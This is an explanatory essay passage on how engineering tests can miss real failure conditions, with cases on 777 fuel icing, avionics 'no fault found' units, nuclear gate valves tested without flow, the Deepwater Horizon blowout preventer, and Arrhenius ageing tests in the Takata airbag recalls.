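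A search of flight records confirmed how little a clean test flight would have meant. Flight 38 was unique among 175,000 flights in its combination of low fuel flow in the cruise, high flow on approach and low fuel temperature. The Shanghai flight was less unusual, and 0.3% of flights shared its combination of temperature and flow. Even if the search for that match covered only the 35,000 Rolls-Royce-powered flights in the data, about a hundred flights matched, and the investigators found no comparable loss of power on any of them. A vulnerable aircraft would therefore pass a test flight in those conditions about 99% of the time, nearly as often as an invulnerable one. (Some of the others may have had smaller blockages that nobody noticed.)

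Instead, Boeing built a rig on the ground with the AAIB's involvement. It held about 3,500 litres of fuel, cooled to as low as −40 °C, and used the same kinds of component as the aircraft from the tank to the heat exchanger. The engineers first injected water into the pump inlet to make a slug of ice crystals. As little as 25 millilitres of water could restrict the flow through the exchanger. But the water in these runs was around a hundred times as concentrated as certification required, so they showed only what would happen if a dense mass of ice reached the exchanger.

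The engineers next tested whether ordinary fuel could produce such a mass. They fitted pipes from the crashed aircraft, sloped them as they would be in flight, and surrounded them with cold fuel and dry ice. After three hours at −12 °C or −20 °C, with a normal amount of water, the pipes had a lining of ice one or two millimetres thick. At −34 °C there was very little ice. Six-hour runs at −20 °C with the same batch of fuel produced anything from almost no ice to a layer about six millimetres deep along the bottom, perhaps because some ice broke away before the end.

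When the engineers then raised the flow, ice came off the walls and collected on the heat exchanger. In one run with no hot oil in the exchanger, the flow fell to about 2,700 kg an hour, close to what the right engine had received, although ice on the pump's inlet screen contributed to the drop. In one run with hot oil, as in a real engine, the flow fell to about 5,000 kg an hour, but this was probably because ice had collected on the inlet screen. In the other hot-oil run, ice did restrict the heat exchanger, but about 7,700 kg an hour still got through, which Sleight and Carter acknowledge was a milder restriction than the one in the accident. The engineers demonstrated each step of the explanation on the rig, but they never reproduced the whole failure at full strength under realistic conditions.

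In separate engine tests, the recorded data matched a restriction at least 25 feet upstream better than one at the heat exchanger. This is only weak evidence against ice blocking the heat exchanger, because those tests used warm fuel and metal plates with fixed holes, which cannot move or pack together as ice does. A change in the right engine's oil pressure supports the ice explanation, since oil pressure changes when the fuel stops cooling the oil. The left engine's data ended too soon to show such a change. The investigators thought it very unlikely that the two engines lost thrust within seven seconds of each other from different causes, but could not rule it out.

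### What certification had not required

The 777 and its engines had passed certification tests that included ice. The rules required fuel saturated with water, plus a set amount of free water, at the most critical temperature for icing likely in service. In its own tests on the heat exchanger, Rolls-Royce used more than twice the required water concentration, but the water was spread evenly through the fuel. Nobody had to show what would happen if ice built up for hours and then arrived within a few seconds.

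The tests had produced a hint of it when the pressure drop across the heat exchanger rose slightly and unexpectedly at the start of one run. The engineers thought that ice had probably built up in the test rig and broken loose, and the test passed when they repeated it. They may well have been right about the source, but the aircraft also had long cold pipes, and the repeat would probably have passed whether or not ice could build up and break loose in them. The rise was small and did not restrict the flow, so its importance is much easier to see in hindsight.

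Engineers have to dismiss some odd results, as the AAIB did when ice blocked the pump's inlet screen six times on its own rig. The investigators attributed the blockages to the way they were adding water, and they had separate evidence for dismissing them. A blocked screen lowers the pressure at the pump enough to trigger a warning, and the recorders showed no such warning on Flight 38. The certification engineers had no separate evidence of this kind and relied on a plausible explanation and a pass.

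After the accident, Boeing first changed how crews flew the aircraft. From September 2008, if the fuel was below −10 °C, crews had to apply maximum climb thrust for at least ten seconds within the three hours before descent, to shed ice while the aircraft still had plenty of height. If an engine did not respond, they were to hold it at idle for 30 seconds so that any ice would melt. Regulators in the US and Europe made these procedures compulsory, and in March 2009 they shortened the three-hour window to two hours.

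Rolls-Royce then redesigned the face of the heat exchanger so that the ends of the tubes sat flush with it. In tests, the new version coped with soft ice in fuel as cold as −44 °C, although ice made on a rig may differ from ice that forms in flight. European regulators required airlines to fit it by January 2011. Sleight and Carter also recommended that regulators review the certification rules to cover the build-up and sudden release of ice, and sponsor research into both. Much of the industry's guidance was still based on work more than fifty years old.

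### "No fault found" in aircraft electronics

Aircraft maintenance crews routinely face a version of this problem. When a pilot reports a fault, mechanics often replace the electronic unit they suspect and send it to a workshop for testing. If it passes, technicians record "no fault found" and return it to stock, where it can be used on another aircraft.

Most avionics engineers put the no-fault-found rate at between 30% and 50%, according to *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014), a review of work published since 1990. This consensus estimate is more than a decade old, and its meaning depends on which events are counted. The review lists seven labels for similar events, including "cannot duplicate", "hidden failures" and "false failures", which organisations use with subtle differences. Ungar, writing on electronics testing, counts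 a unit if it passes its first test at the depot. That excludes a computer that hangs and works again after a restart, because nobody sends it in. Baker (2019) describes workshops that find and repair an unrelated fault in a removed unit. The removal then looks justified in the records, although the original fault is still in the aircraft.

*CTMA Project #: 140701*, from the US manufacturing research consortium NCMS, puts the US Defense Department's spending on removing and replacing such units at about $2 billion a year.

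A bench test can easily miss a real fault. In Aviation Today's *Special Report Avoiding NFF* (2005), a Honeywell employee recalls ageing equipment that became marginal under heat and vibration, failed in flight, and was "perfect in the test environment". Some faults appeared only after two hours in the air. Others open a circuit for less than a ten-millionth of a second, so a tester must be monitoring that circuit at that instant to detect them. In *Navy's First Intermittent Fault Detection & Isolation System (IFDIS)*, Gardner (2015) estimated that the US Navy would need hundreds of hours to test one unit fully for intermittent faults with conventional equipment. NCMS's *Wiring Issues Solved at NSWC Crane* also describes conventional testers as unsuited to the job. Both documents make the case for a new tester, so they are better evidence that conventional tests miss intermittent faults than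 of how many they miss.

An older US comparison gives more direct evidence. Hardware that had gone through temperature cycling and random vibration needed about half as many removals in the field as identical hardware that had not. Much of the reduction was in units that tested as sound after removal. Temperature cycling and vibration expose weak joints so that technicians can repair them, but they cannot stop a mechanic from removing the wrong unit. Some of the "no fault found" units must therefore have had real defects. The comparison does not show what share of all such units had them, particularly in newer electronics.

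There is also no standard test with heat and vibration that would show whether any given unit has a fault. *MIL-PRF-32516*, a US military specification, includes guidance on heating units to find temperature-related faults. It warns that no single method can reproduce an intermittent fault in every unit, and recommends starting from the conditions under which the unit failed.

### Were most of the units sound?

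There is a good case that most of these units are sound and that mechanics should have left them in the aircraft. In Baker's example, the fault is in the wiring, but mechanics replace one unit after another as the fault returns, and inspect the wiring only when they have run out of units. Every unit they removed may be sound, and the workshop is right to pass it. Khan and colleagues reproduce a list of ten causes that includes poor fault reports, inaccurate manuals, pressure to get the aircraft flying again and bad connectors. Only one of the ten is an intermittent fault inside the unit, though the list does not show how common each cause is.

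The overall pass rate can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose 40 of every 100 removed units pass on the bench. The workshop would record that rate if 40 units were sound and the test caught all 60 defective ones, or if all 100 were defective and the test missed 40.

The aircraft's behavior after the unit is replaced is more informative. If the fault returns with a new unit installed, the old one probably wasn't the cause, or wasn't the only cause. If the fault disappears, the old unit is more likely to have been the cause, but this isn't certain, because unplugging one unit and plugging in another can also fix a bad connection.

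The unit's own history can be stronger evidence. Suppose mechanics wrongly remove one sound unit in twenty each year (an invented figure). If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a particular sound unit is removed three years running is one in 8,000. If the unit was in a different aircraft each time, faulty wiring in one aircraft cannot explain the repeated removals. In the older US comparison, units removed unusually often were also especially good candidates for testing under heat and vibration.

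Age is a weaker clue. *The Right Stuff for Aging Electronics/Intermittence/No Fault Found* argues that a unit whose no-fault-found rate rises with age probably has a physical fault. That is reasonable, but the aircraft's wiring and connectors age too, so the fault may be outside the unit. The best evidence is a failure reproduced in the unit alone, under the heat or vibration in which the crew reported it. A pass under those conditions is also much stronger evidence that the unit is sound, provided the test would usually catch the suspected defect.

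Operators have a financial reason to lower the rate whichever explanation is right. Khan and colleagues imagine a fleet that returns 100 units a year at £10,000 each. If half pass on the bench, the operator spends £500,000 a year on returns where no fault is found. Better tests would reduce that cost by catching more real defects. Telling mechanics to stop removing units they cannot prove faulty would reduce it too, but would leave any units with intermittent faults in the aircraft.

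## Do valves tested without flow work against full flow?

Nuclear plants depend on valves that sit still for months and then have to move during an accident. Operators test them by opening and closing them, usually in a pipe with no pressure or flow. In an accident, some of these valves would have to close while water or steam rushed out through a broken pipe, and operators can't break a pipe in a working plant to test that. After a serious incident in 1985, US engineers measured how much harder it is to close a valve under those conditions than in the usual test.

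### Why the largest load is missing from the test

A gate valve stops the flow with a metal disc that slides down across the pipe and wedges between two ring-shaped seats. A stem connects the disc to an electric motor and gears outside the valve. The stem leaves the valve body through packing, a tight seal that keeps the water in and rubs on the stem as it moves.

As the disc comes down into moving water, the pressure upstream becomes much higher than the pressure downstream. The difference pushes the disc sideways against its guides and seat, so the motor has to overcome friction to lower it. A static test has no flow and equal pressure on both sides of the disc, so this friction is absent.

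DeWall and Steele, in *BWR Reactor Water Cleanup System Flexible Wedge Gate Isolation Valve Qualification* (1989), give the formula that the industry used to choose motors. For a closing valve it is:

thrust = valve factor × disc area × pressure difference + stem area × pressure + packing friction

Thrust is the force along the stem. The valve factor, which DeWall and Steele call the disc factor, works much like a coefficient of friction, and manufacturers normally set it at 0.3. The middle term accounts for pressure inside the valve, which pushes the stem out and so makes closing harder and opening easier.

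Take an illustrative valve with a disc 10 inches across, a stem 2 inches across and 1,500 pounds of force (lbf) of packing friction. Let the pressure and the pressure difference both be 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about 70 times atmospheric pressure. The disc has an area of 78.5 square inches and the stem 3.14, so with a valve factor of 0.3:

thrust = 0.3 × 78.5 × 1,000 + 3.14 × 1,000 + 1,500 ≈ 28,200 lbf

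Suppose the plant has set the motor to cut out at 32,000 lbf.

| Condition | Valve factor | Thrust needed | Result at a 32,000 lbf cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test, no pressure | Has no effect | 1,500 lbf | Closes |
| Full flow | 0.3 | 28,200 lbf | Closes |
| Full flow | 0.5 | 43,900 lbf | Stops before it is shut |

The static test needs less than 5% of the available thrust, and the valve would pass it just as easily with a factor of 0.5 as with 0.3. But the valve can close against full flow only if the factor is below about 0.35. A test with some flow could also mislead, because this valve would close against 700 psi even with a factor of 0.5.

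### The valves at Davis-Besse

Early on 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater, which removes heat from the reactor by boiling in two steam generators. Auxiliary pumps should have taken over. An operator mistakenly triggered the safety system with the signal for low steam pressure, which indicates a broken pipe. *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that this signal closes a steam generator's isolation valve so that the pumps do not feed a ruptured generator. Neither generator had ruptured, but both isolation valves closed, and operators could not reopen them from the control room.

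Workers had to open the valves by hand and restart the auxiliary pumps, which had also tripped. By then the steam generators had essentially boiled dry. The operators brought the reactor to a stable shutdown with no major damage or abnormal release of radioactivity.

*Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the NRC investigators' report, describes the valve fault. Each valve had a torque switch, which stops the motor when the torque exceeds a set limit. A wedged disc needs a strong pull to free it, so the controls bypassed the switch for the first part of the opening stroke. At Davis-Besse the bypass ended too early, while there was still a large pressure difference across the disc. The torque exceeded the limit, and the switch stopped the motor. According to the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, the motor was strong enough, because opening the valve needed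 2.9 horsepower and 4.0 was available.

In a static test, the load drops as soon as the disc comes free, so it hardly matters when the bypass ends. Neither valve had ever been tested with a pressure difference across it, and the investigators noted that the industry generally did not run such tests. The plant's documents also listed closing as the valves' only safety function, although they would have to reopen in some accidents.

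Toledo Edison first worked out the cause of the failure mainly by analysis. The NRC team was concerned that nobody had reproduced the failure, and the company then tested the valves with a pressure difference across them. One valve opened at 350 psi, only just opened at 750 psi, and failed twice in a row at 1,050 psi. The other failed one of three tests at 1,050 psi, so it could easily have passed a single test at full pressure.

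The first of these valves had already failed in March 1984, when it closed automatically and would not reopen until someone cranked it by hand. Engineers inspected it, found nothing wrong and did not try to reproduce the failure. They decided that the motor must have driven the disc too far into its seat, so they lowered the closing torque and tested the valve with no pressure difference. It passed, but it probably would have passed even if they were wrong about the cause. The plant then returned it to service.

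The plant had two valves so that it could survive the failure of one, but the bypass ended too early on both. NRC's *Issue 122* classes their failure to reopen as a common-mode failure, in which one kind of fault disables several parts meant to back each other up.

### The Idaho flow tests

Davis-Besse showed that a static test could miss a wrong setting. An error in the thrust formula could also go unnoticed, because few people had measured the thrust a valve needs to close against the flow from a broken pipe. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research body, tested valves on steam in 1980, but DeWall and Steele point out that these go/no-go tests measured neither thrust nor torque. The results therefore don't show whether a valve that passed had a large margin or almost none.

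The NRC therefore paid the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to run full-scale tests. In the first series, at a facility in Huntsville, Alabama, DeWall and Steele tested two 6-inch valves of the kind that isolates a hot-water line leaving a boiling-water reactor. They cut each stem in half and inserted a load cell to measure the thrust directly. Nitrogen pressurised a large tank of heated water. To simulate a broken pipe, another valve opened in about a third of a second and released the water into the open air. The test valve then took 30 seconds to close against the flow.

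The first valve, made by Anchor-Darling, was of a design used for 40% of the isolation valves in such lines. The researchers gave it an oversized motor so that it would close even if it needed more thrust than expected. It needed a third more than the highest calculated closing thrust. For the second valve, made by Velan, a factor of 0.5 was just enough. The usual 0.3 held only when the valves opened in cold water without flow.

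A second series in Germany in 1989 covered three 6-inch and three 10-inch valves. In NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-40* (1990), which lists 18 tests against simulated pipe breaks from the two series, a factor of 0.3 gave too little thrust in every test, and 0.5 gave too little in ten of them. These five show the range:

| Valve | Pressure difference | Fluid | Thrust needed to close | Was a factor of 0.5 enough? |
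|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch Walworth | 1,100 psi | Hot water | 12,000 lbf | Yes |
| 6-inch Velan | 990 psi | Hot water | 15,000 lbf | Yes |
| 6-inch Anchor/Darling | 990 psi | Hot water | 20,000 lbf | No |
| 10-inch Powell | 1,040 psi | Steam | 29,000 lbf | Yes |
| 10-inch Velan | 990 psi | Steam | 33,000 lbf | No |

(A valve's nominal size is that of its pipe. The 10-inch valves evidently had smaller discs than the 10-inch disc in the worked case, so their thrusts are not directly comparable with it.)

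Using a higher factor in the formula would not have been enough, because valves of four of the six designs tested damaged themselves as they closed. In the first Anchor-Darling valve, DeWall and Steele found that the lower edge of the disc had bent and torn where it slid along the guides. The formula is accurate only if the load rises in proportion to the pressure, and it no longer does once metal starts to gouge metal. The NRC called these valves "unpredictable" and concluded that only a test of the valve itself or a prototype under accident conditions could establish how much thrust the valve needs.

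Valves that damaged themselves in a simulated pipe break worked normally at lower flows, so gentler tests didn't identify them. Some tests also missed the problem because they started with the valve partly closed, and the damage could begin before the disc was halfway down. Water temperature mattered too. The Anchor-Darling valve damaged itself in water 10 °F below boiling, but its thrust stayed within the 0.5 calculation when the water was much further below boiling.

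When opening, the valves often needed the most thrust well after the disc had left its seat. This supports Toledo Edison's explanation of the Davis-Besse failure, because a bypass that covers only the first pull can end just before the hardest part of the stroke.

The results come from a handful of valves, and most plant valves will never have to close on a pipe break, so they do not show that two-thirds of all gate valves would gouge themselves in use. The low valve factor was a more general problem, since the tested valves needed more thrust than predicted, whether in steam, hot water or cold water. British and German researchers had also found internal damage in a different design, the parallel-disc gate valve, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-72*.

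### Static tests can overstate the motor's thrust

A valve's margin also depends on how much thrust its motor can deliver. With the right instruments, a static test can measure how hard the motor pushes as the disc wedges into its seat, but the Idaho measurements showed that the motor can't push as hard during an accident.

The torque switch responds to the motor's twisting force, and threads on the stem convert this into thrust:

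thrust = torque ÷ stem factor

The stem factor depends on the shape of the threads and the friction between them. DeWall and Steele found that it rose with load, so the same torque produced less thrust under heavier load. Most engineers had treated it as a constant for each valve. Momentum added to the error because, when little resisted the disc, the moving parts drove it into the seat with more thrust than expected from the switch setting.

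In the worked case, suppose a static test shows 32,000 lbf of thrust and the stem factor is 15% higher under full load (the 15% is invented). The motor then delivers only about 27,800 lbf. The valve needs 28,200 lbf even with a valve factor of 0.3, so it would not close. A static test can therefore leave out most of the load and also overstate the thrust available to meet it.

### From one-off tests to periodic checks

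In Generic Letter 89-10, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), the NRC told plant operators that motor-operated valves would fail under design-basis conditions "much more often than had previously been estimated". Design-basis conditions are the worst that a plant's safety analysis requires it to survive. The NRC asked operators to work out the largest pressure difference each valve would face, correct the switch settings, and test the valve in place at that pressure or flow where practicable. Operators had five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer.

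The letter did not recommend simulating a pipe break in a plant. If a valve could not be tested in place, the operator could use full-load results from a similar valve or a prototype. If no such results existed, the operator could set the switches from the best available calculation and then obtain the missing data. This was a sensible compromise, but until operators had the data, some valves depended on the kind of calculation that the Idaho tests had called into question.

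In October 1990, after the second series of tests, the NRC (1990) gave boiling-water reactors a shorter deadline for the isolation valves most like those tested. Operators had to correct any deficiencies within 18 months or by the end of the next refuelling outage, whichever was later. The NRC judged that nothing had to be corrected immediately.

EPRI ran its own flow tests and developed a prediction method that calculates thrust from a valve's internal dimensions, its materials and the flow conditions, rather than applying a single factor to all valves. In the tests, a Borg-Warner valve showed high friction, and the company was recommending a factor of 0.45 to its customers by 1993, according to an NRC note from that year. NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-48* (1996) reported lessons from EPRI's programme and also questioned the gear and motor efficiencies assumed in the calculations.

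Under Generic Letter 89-10, a valve that had passed a full-load test did not need another unless someone replaced, modified or substantially overhauled it. But friction can change as a valve ages. In 1996 the NRC issued another letter, *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves*, repeating that timing a valve's stroke and checking it for leaks were not sufficient. Most operators responded by joining a shared programme. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that these operators tested valves at their plants over five years to see whether friction increased.

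US regulations now require each plant to have a programme that ensures its motor-operated valves can still perform their design-basis functions. In the shared programme, the interval between diagnostic tests depends on how important the valve is to safety and how much margin it has. NRC inspections that ended in 2022 still found weaknesses in how operators related tests to accident conditions. For example, some had set a valve to close tightly in still water without a valid test or analysis showing that it would also close tightly against flow. Many of the problems were minor because the valves had spare margin.

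### Valves that jam after they close

Gate valves can also jam shut through pressure locking or thermal binding, and in 1995 the NRC asked operators to look for valves at risk (Generic Letter 95-07). An ordinary static test is likely to miss both problems, because they depend on what happens between closing and opening.

In pressure locking, high-pressure water gets into the space between the two faces of the disc and the valve's cover. If the pressure in the pipe then falls, for instance because the pipe has broken elsewhere, the trapped water pushes both faces outwards against their seats. Heating the trapped water can have the same effect, because it has almost no room to expand.

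Suppose that the valve in the worked case has trapped water at 1,000 psi and the pipe is empty on both sides. The friction now acts on two faces, while the pressure on the stem helps to open the valve:

thrust = 2 × 0.3 × 78.5 × 1,000 + 1,500 − 3.14 × 1,000 ≈ 45,500 lbf

This is far more than the motor's 32,000 lbf, even with the lower valve factor and no flow. The figure is rough because it leaves out the bending of the metal and the pull needed to free the wedge.

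Thermal binding happens when a valve closes hot and then cools. The body and the wedge-shaped disc may shrink by different amounts, and the body can grip the disc so tightly that the motor cannot pull it out. This is the reverse of what happened to Starliner's thrusters, which failed when hot and recovered as they cooled. If the pipe warms up again before a mechanic tests the valve, the valve may open normally. A test that opens and closes the valve at one temperature cannot detect the problem, even if that temperature is the highest in service. A representative test has to close the valve hot, let it cool, and then open it.

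Engineers have developed calculations for pressure locking and thermal binding and compared them with tests. *Development of validated pressure locking methodology for gate valves* describes a method that accounts for bending in both the valve body and the disc, and reports good agreement with data from a utility and the Idaho laboratory. *Flow loop testing validation of thermal binding model for wedge gate valves* describes experiments that systematically varied the relevant conditions. The calculated thrust was at least as high as the measured thrust in every test. The developers of the methods wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

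### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

Offshore drilling has a similar problem with blowout preventers, the stacks of large valves that crews close if oil and gas start to surge up a well. The last resort is usually the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. On 20 April 2010 a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven people died, and the preventer failed to seal the well.

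The crew had routinely operated the preventer's valves and checked that they held pressure. A pressure test of a blind shear ram closes it on an empty hole in a still well, so it shows that the blades can move and the seals can hold, but not that the ram can cut a pipe or that the pipe will be within the blades' reach in an emergency. In the blowout, the pipe had buckled and lay partly outside that reach, so the ram could not cut it cleanly and seal the hole.

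Investigators agreed that the pipe had buckled but disagreed about why. The engineering firm Det Norske Veritas, which examined the recovered preventer for the US government, concluded that the flow had pushed the pipe upwards while a closed valve higher in the stack held it. The US Chemical Safety Board attributed the buckling to the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the pipe. The Board also concluded that an automatic emergency system had probably closed the blades on the night of the accident, whereas others thought the blades had closed about two days later.

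The disagreement affects what a representative test would need to include. If the flow bent the pipe, the test needs a strong flow. According to the Board, pressure can bend a pipe even after other valves have stopped the flow, so a flow test without the right pressures could miss this kind of bending. A committee of the National Academy of Engineering concluded more broadly that nobody had designed or tested the preventer for the dynamic conditions it probably faced.

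US regulators have since rewritten the rules and amended them more than once. Operators must now show by test that the shear rams can cut the kinds of pipe they will use in the well, and must test the automatic emergency system once the preventer is on the sea floor. The older routine tests left out both checks. The new tests still don't involve closing a preventer on a real blowout, so confidence that it would work in one depends partly on calculation, as it does for a nuclear valve in a pipe break.

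### What static tests are good for

Static tests are still useful. They are cheap, and an operator can repeat them under nearly the same conditions for years, so a change in the result probably reflects a change in the valve. In Generic Letter 89-10, the NRC calls stroke timing a useful tool because a change in stroke time can reveal deterioration, especially in valves with direct-current motors. Moving the valve also exercises it and gives some evidence that it will respond when needed. A static test with instruments attached can also reveal tight packing and badly set switches.

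Full-flow tests are expensive and can damage the valve, as the Idaho tests did. A plant that tested every isolation valve against a simulated pipe break might return some to service in worse condition. It makes more sense to qualify the design by running the full-flow test on a prototype, then use static tests to check that each installed valve is still in good order. This works only if the installed valves resemble the prototype in the ways that affect friction.

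A static test can also miss a fault that is already present. NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-37* describes an actuator in which small metal keys that lock a gear to its shaft had sheared. The valve still seemed to work adequately in normal flow, so the operator did not realise at first how serious the problem was.

### When can a calculation replace a flow test?

A calculation can replace a flow test if earlier flow tests have shown that it works for that kind of valve. Most importantly, the valve must behave predictably under full load. *NRC test results and operations experience provide insights for new gate valve* presents an improved thrust equation and limits it to classes of valve that tests have shown to be predictable. Good agreement at half pressure is not enough, because a valve that gouges its guides in a pipe break may still follow the equation closely at half that pressure.

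The calculation also has to match the individual valve in its current condition. DeWall and Steele warned that small differences in design can make large differences in thrust, and that the methods of the time could not detect them. Even two valves of the same model may differ in thrust if one has more clearance around its disc. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the friction values from the operators' shared programme are not a general database for calculating thrust in other valves. NRC inspectors also found that some operators had taken a valve apart and reassembled it without checking whether the original justification still applied.

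For a predictable valve, a test at partial flow can supply the missing friction value. If the valve in the worked case needs 17,000 lbf to close against 500 psi, the formula gives a valve factor of about 0.355. At 1,000 psi the valve would then need about 32,500 lbf, slightly more than its motor can deliver. It would therefore probably fail in the accident, although a test that recorded only whether it closed at 500 psi would have suggested that it was sound.

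## Can a harsher, shorter test stand in for years of milder service?

A valve closes in seconds, so engineers can run a full-flow test in real time. Many other parts fail only after ten or twenty years, so engineers test them by accelerated ageing. They make conditions harsher than in service so that the part deteriorates faster, then calculate how much service the test represents. According to the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*, such a test can estimate a part's life only if engineers can extrapolate the results to normal levels of stress.

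### The Arrhenius model

The harsher condition is usually heat. Much of the damage inside a part comes from chemical reactions or from atoms moving about, and both need enough energy to get over a barrier. At a higher temperature more of the atoms have that energy, so the damage builds up faster. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate:

rate = constant × exp(−Ea/kT)

If a part fails once a fixed amount of damage has built up, its life is inversely proportional to this rate. In lecture notes on the subject, Maghsoodloo (2014) divides the life at the service temperature by the life at the test temperature. The constant cancels, which leaves the acceleration factor:

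AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

AF is the number of service hours that one hour of testing represents, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power that follows. Ea is the activation energy, the height of the barrier, in electronvolts (eV). k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin (Govan, *Accelerated Life Testing*). T_use and T_test are the service and test temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

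Analog Devices' *Details of reliability calculations* describes a typical use. The company runs its chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and uses the results to estimate their reliability over ten years at 55 °C. These temperatures are 398.15 K and 328.15 K, so

1/328.15 − 1/398.15 = 0.000536

Dividing by k gives 6.22, and the acceleration factor is exp(6.22 × Ea). Analog Devices uses an activation energy of 0.7 eV, which gives a factor of about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent 78,000 hours of service. At 0.4 eV the factor is about 12, and the same test represents 12,000 hours.

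| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Service represented by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |

If engineers assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV but the mechanism that makes the chips fail has one of 0.4 eV, a test they think represents nine years of service represents only sixteen months. The test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same chips would pass in the same oven either way. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* notes that once engineers assume an activation energy, that assumption alone determines the acceleration factor in the formula.

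Engineers can measure the activation energy, instead of assuming it, by testing at a second temperature. A mechanism with an activation energy of 0.7 eV runs about 3.3 times as fast at 150 °C as at 125 °C, whereas one at 0.4 eV runs only twice as fast. But if every part passes at both temperatures, there are no lifetimes to compare, and the engineers still have to assume a value.

### When the formula holds

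A correctly measured activation energy can still give the wrong lifetime if a different mechanism causes the failures in service. Suppose, with invented lifetimes, that a chip at 125 °C would fail from corrosion (activation energy 0.7 eV) after 2,000 hours and from a slow leak of charge (0.4 eV) after 4,000. Every chip in the oven fails from corrosion, which is 78 times slower at 55 °C, so the engineers predict a life of 2,000 × 78 hours, or nearly 18 years. But the leak is only 12 times slower at 55 °C, so the chips fail from it after 4,000 × 12 hours, or five and a half years. The formula therefore requires the same mechanism to cause the failures at both temperatures, which is harder to know the further apart the temperatures are.

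The calculation also works only if temperature is the only factor that matters. Delserro Engineering Solutions, a test laboratory, warns that a test at constant temperature will not produce failures caused by thermal cycling. A solder joint cracks because the metals around it expand and shrink by different amounts each time they warm and cool. In an oven that stays at 125 °C, they expand only once. Humidity can make the calculation wrong too, since an oven may dry out a part that would get damp in service.

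The last condition concerns healing, since some damage repairs itself given time or warmth. A hot test may repair damage that would persist in service, which makes the part look better than it is. It may also look worse than it is if a fast test leaves out rest periods in which the part would have recovered.

### Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator is a steel canister of solid propellant, which burns within a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. In 2000 the Japanese supplier Takata began making inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate, which readily absorbs water. Years later, some of these inflators burst when the airbag deployed and threw steel fragments at drivers and passengers, killing some of them. The recalls became the largest in US automotive history.

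The US government did not specify tests for inflators, so carmakers set the requirements. Takata's *Report of TK Holdings Inc. Pursuant to Paragraph 33.a* (2016), which its lawyers wrote for the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the company's 1998 tests. Takata heated the propellant at 107 °C for up to 816 hours, when carmakers usually required 400, and cycled it between −40 °C and 105 °C up to 305 times, when they usually required 200. The propellant hardly changed, and Takata concluded that it was very robust.

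Assuming, for illustration, an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the 816 hours of heating at 107 °C would represent about 33 years at 25 °C. But a later technical report, Takata (2016), puts the earliest rupture from ageing at about seven years.

The formula fails here because heat alone does not cause the damage. In *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, NHTSA's expert reports that all the investigating laboratories found that high temperature alone tends to dry the propellant. The standard temperature cycles dried it too. Moisture left the propellant in the hot part of each cycle, and in the cold part the inflator drew in very cold air, which holds almost no water. A longer test of either kind would have dried the propellant further.

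The Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology, a German laboratory that Takata hired, compared inflators from Florida cars with inflators that had been through carmakers' tests. The tested inflators held only 30% to 60% as much moisture as the Florida ones, depending on the propellant. Some specifications included a humidity test, but Takata acknowledges that its 2005 tests of a reformulated propellant did not combine high humidity with temperature cycling.

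### What years in a car did to the propellant

In service, water vapour slowly diffused into the inflator through its rubber and plastic seals. The small booster charge that lights the main propellant absorbed most of it at first. When the inside of the inflator reached roughly 50 to 65 °C in a hot parked car, the booster released some of this water and the main propellant absorbed it. The moisture allowed small grains of ammonium nitrate to merge into larger ones as the temperature rose and fell each day, and pores opened between them.

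Sound propellant burns from the surface inwards, but in porous propellant, hot gas enters the pores and ignites much of the material at once. Blomquist gives a normal peak pressure of about 40 megapascals (400 times atmospheric pressure). In inflators with damaged propellant, the pressure rose to between 80 and 100 megapascals and burst the housing.

As the inflators' propellant deteriorated, peak pressure stayed normal and even fell slightly, until the damage passed a threshold and very high pressures appeared. An engineer who tested the inflators for only part of their lives would have been reassured, and extrapolating from the early results would have led them to predict slightly lower pressures with age.

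The factory leak test also could not detect water slowly diffusing into the inflators, which Takata found was the main way water entered. The test measured how fast helium escaped through gaps in the seals. In one series that Blomquist describes, 47 of 50 inflators returned from the field still met the production limit for helium leaks.

By May 2016 Takata had fired about 245,000 returned inflators, of which 660 ruptured. The rate was 0.58% for inflators from the most humid climate zone, about ten times the rate for the next zone, and none from the driest zone ruptured. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) shows that the car mattered too. For one version of a passenger inflator, 188 of 6,452 from one vehicle model failed, compared with none of 9,264 from another. Differences in age explain some of this, but some cars also got hotter inside than others parked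 in the same climate.

The engineering firm Exponent, working for Honda, built a computer model of the whole process for the worst type of inflator. Blomquist quotes these estimates of how long the propellant takes to become dangerous:

| City | Years until a risk of rupture |
|---|---|
| Miami | 8.3 |
| Houston | 9.0 |
| Phoenix | 11.8 |
| Washington, DC | 12.6 |
| Detroit | 14.5 |
| Denver | 19.1 |

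Miami comes first in the model because its air is humid as well as hot. A calculation based on heat alone would probably put Phoenix first, because its summers are much hotter. The exact years are less certain than the order. Changing the propellant's assumed initial moisture to an older production limit lowers Miami's figure to 6.4 years, and Blomquist wanted more evidence that the model could handle differences between vehicles.

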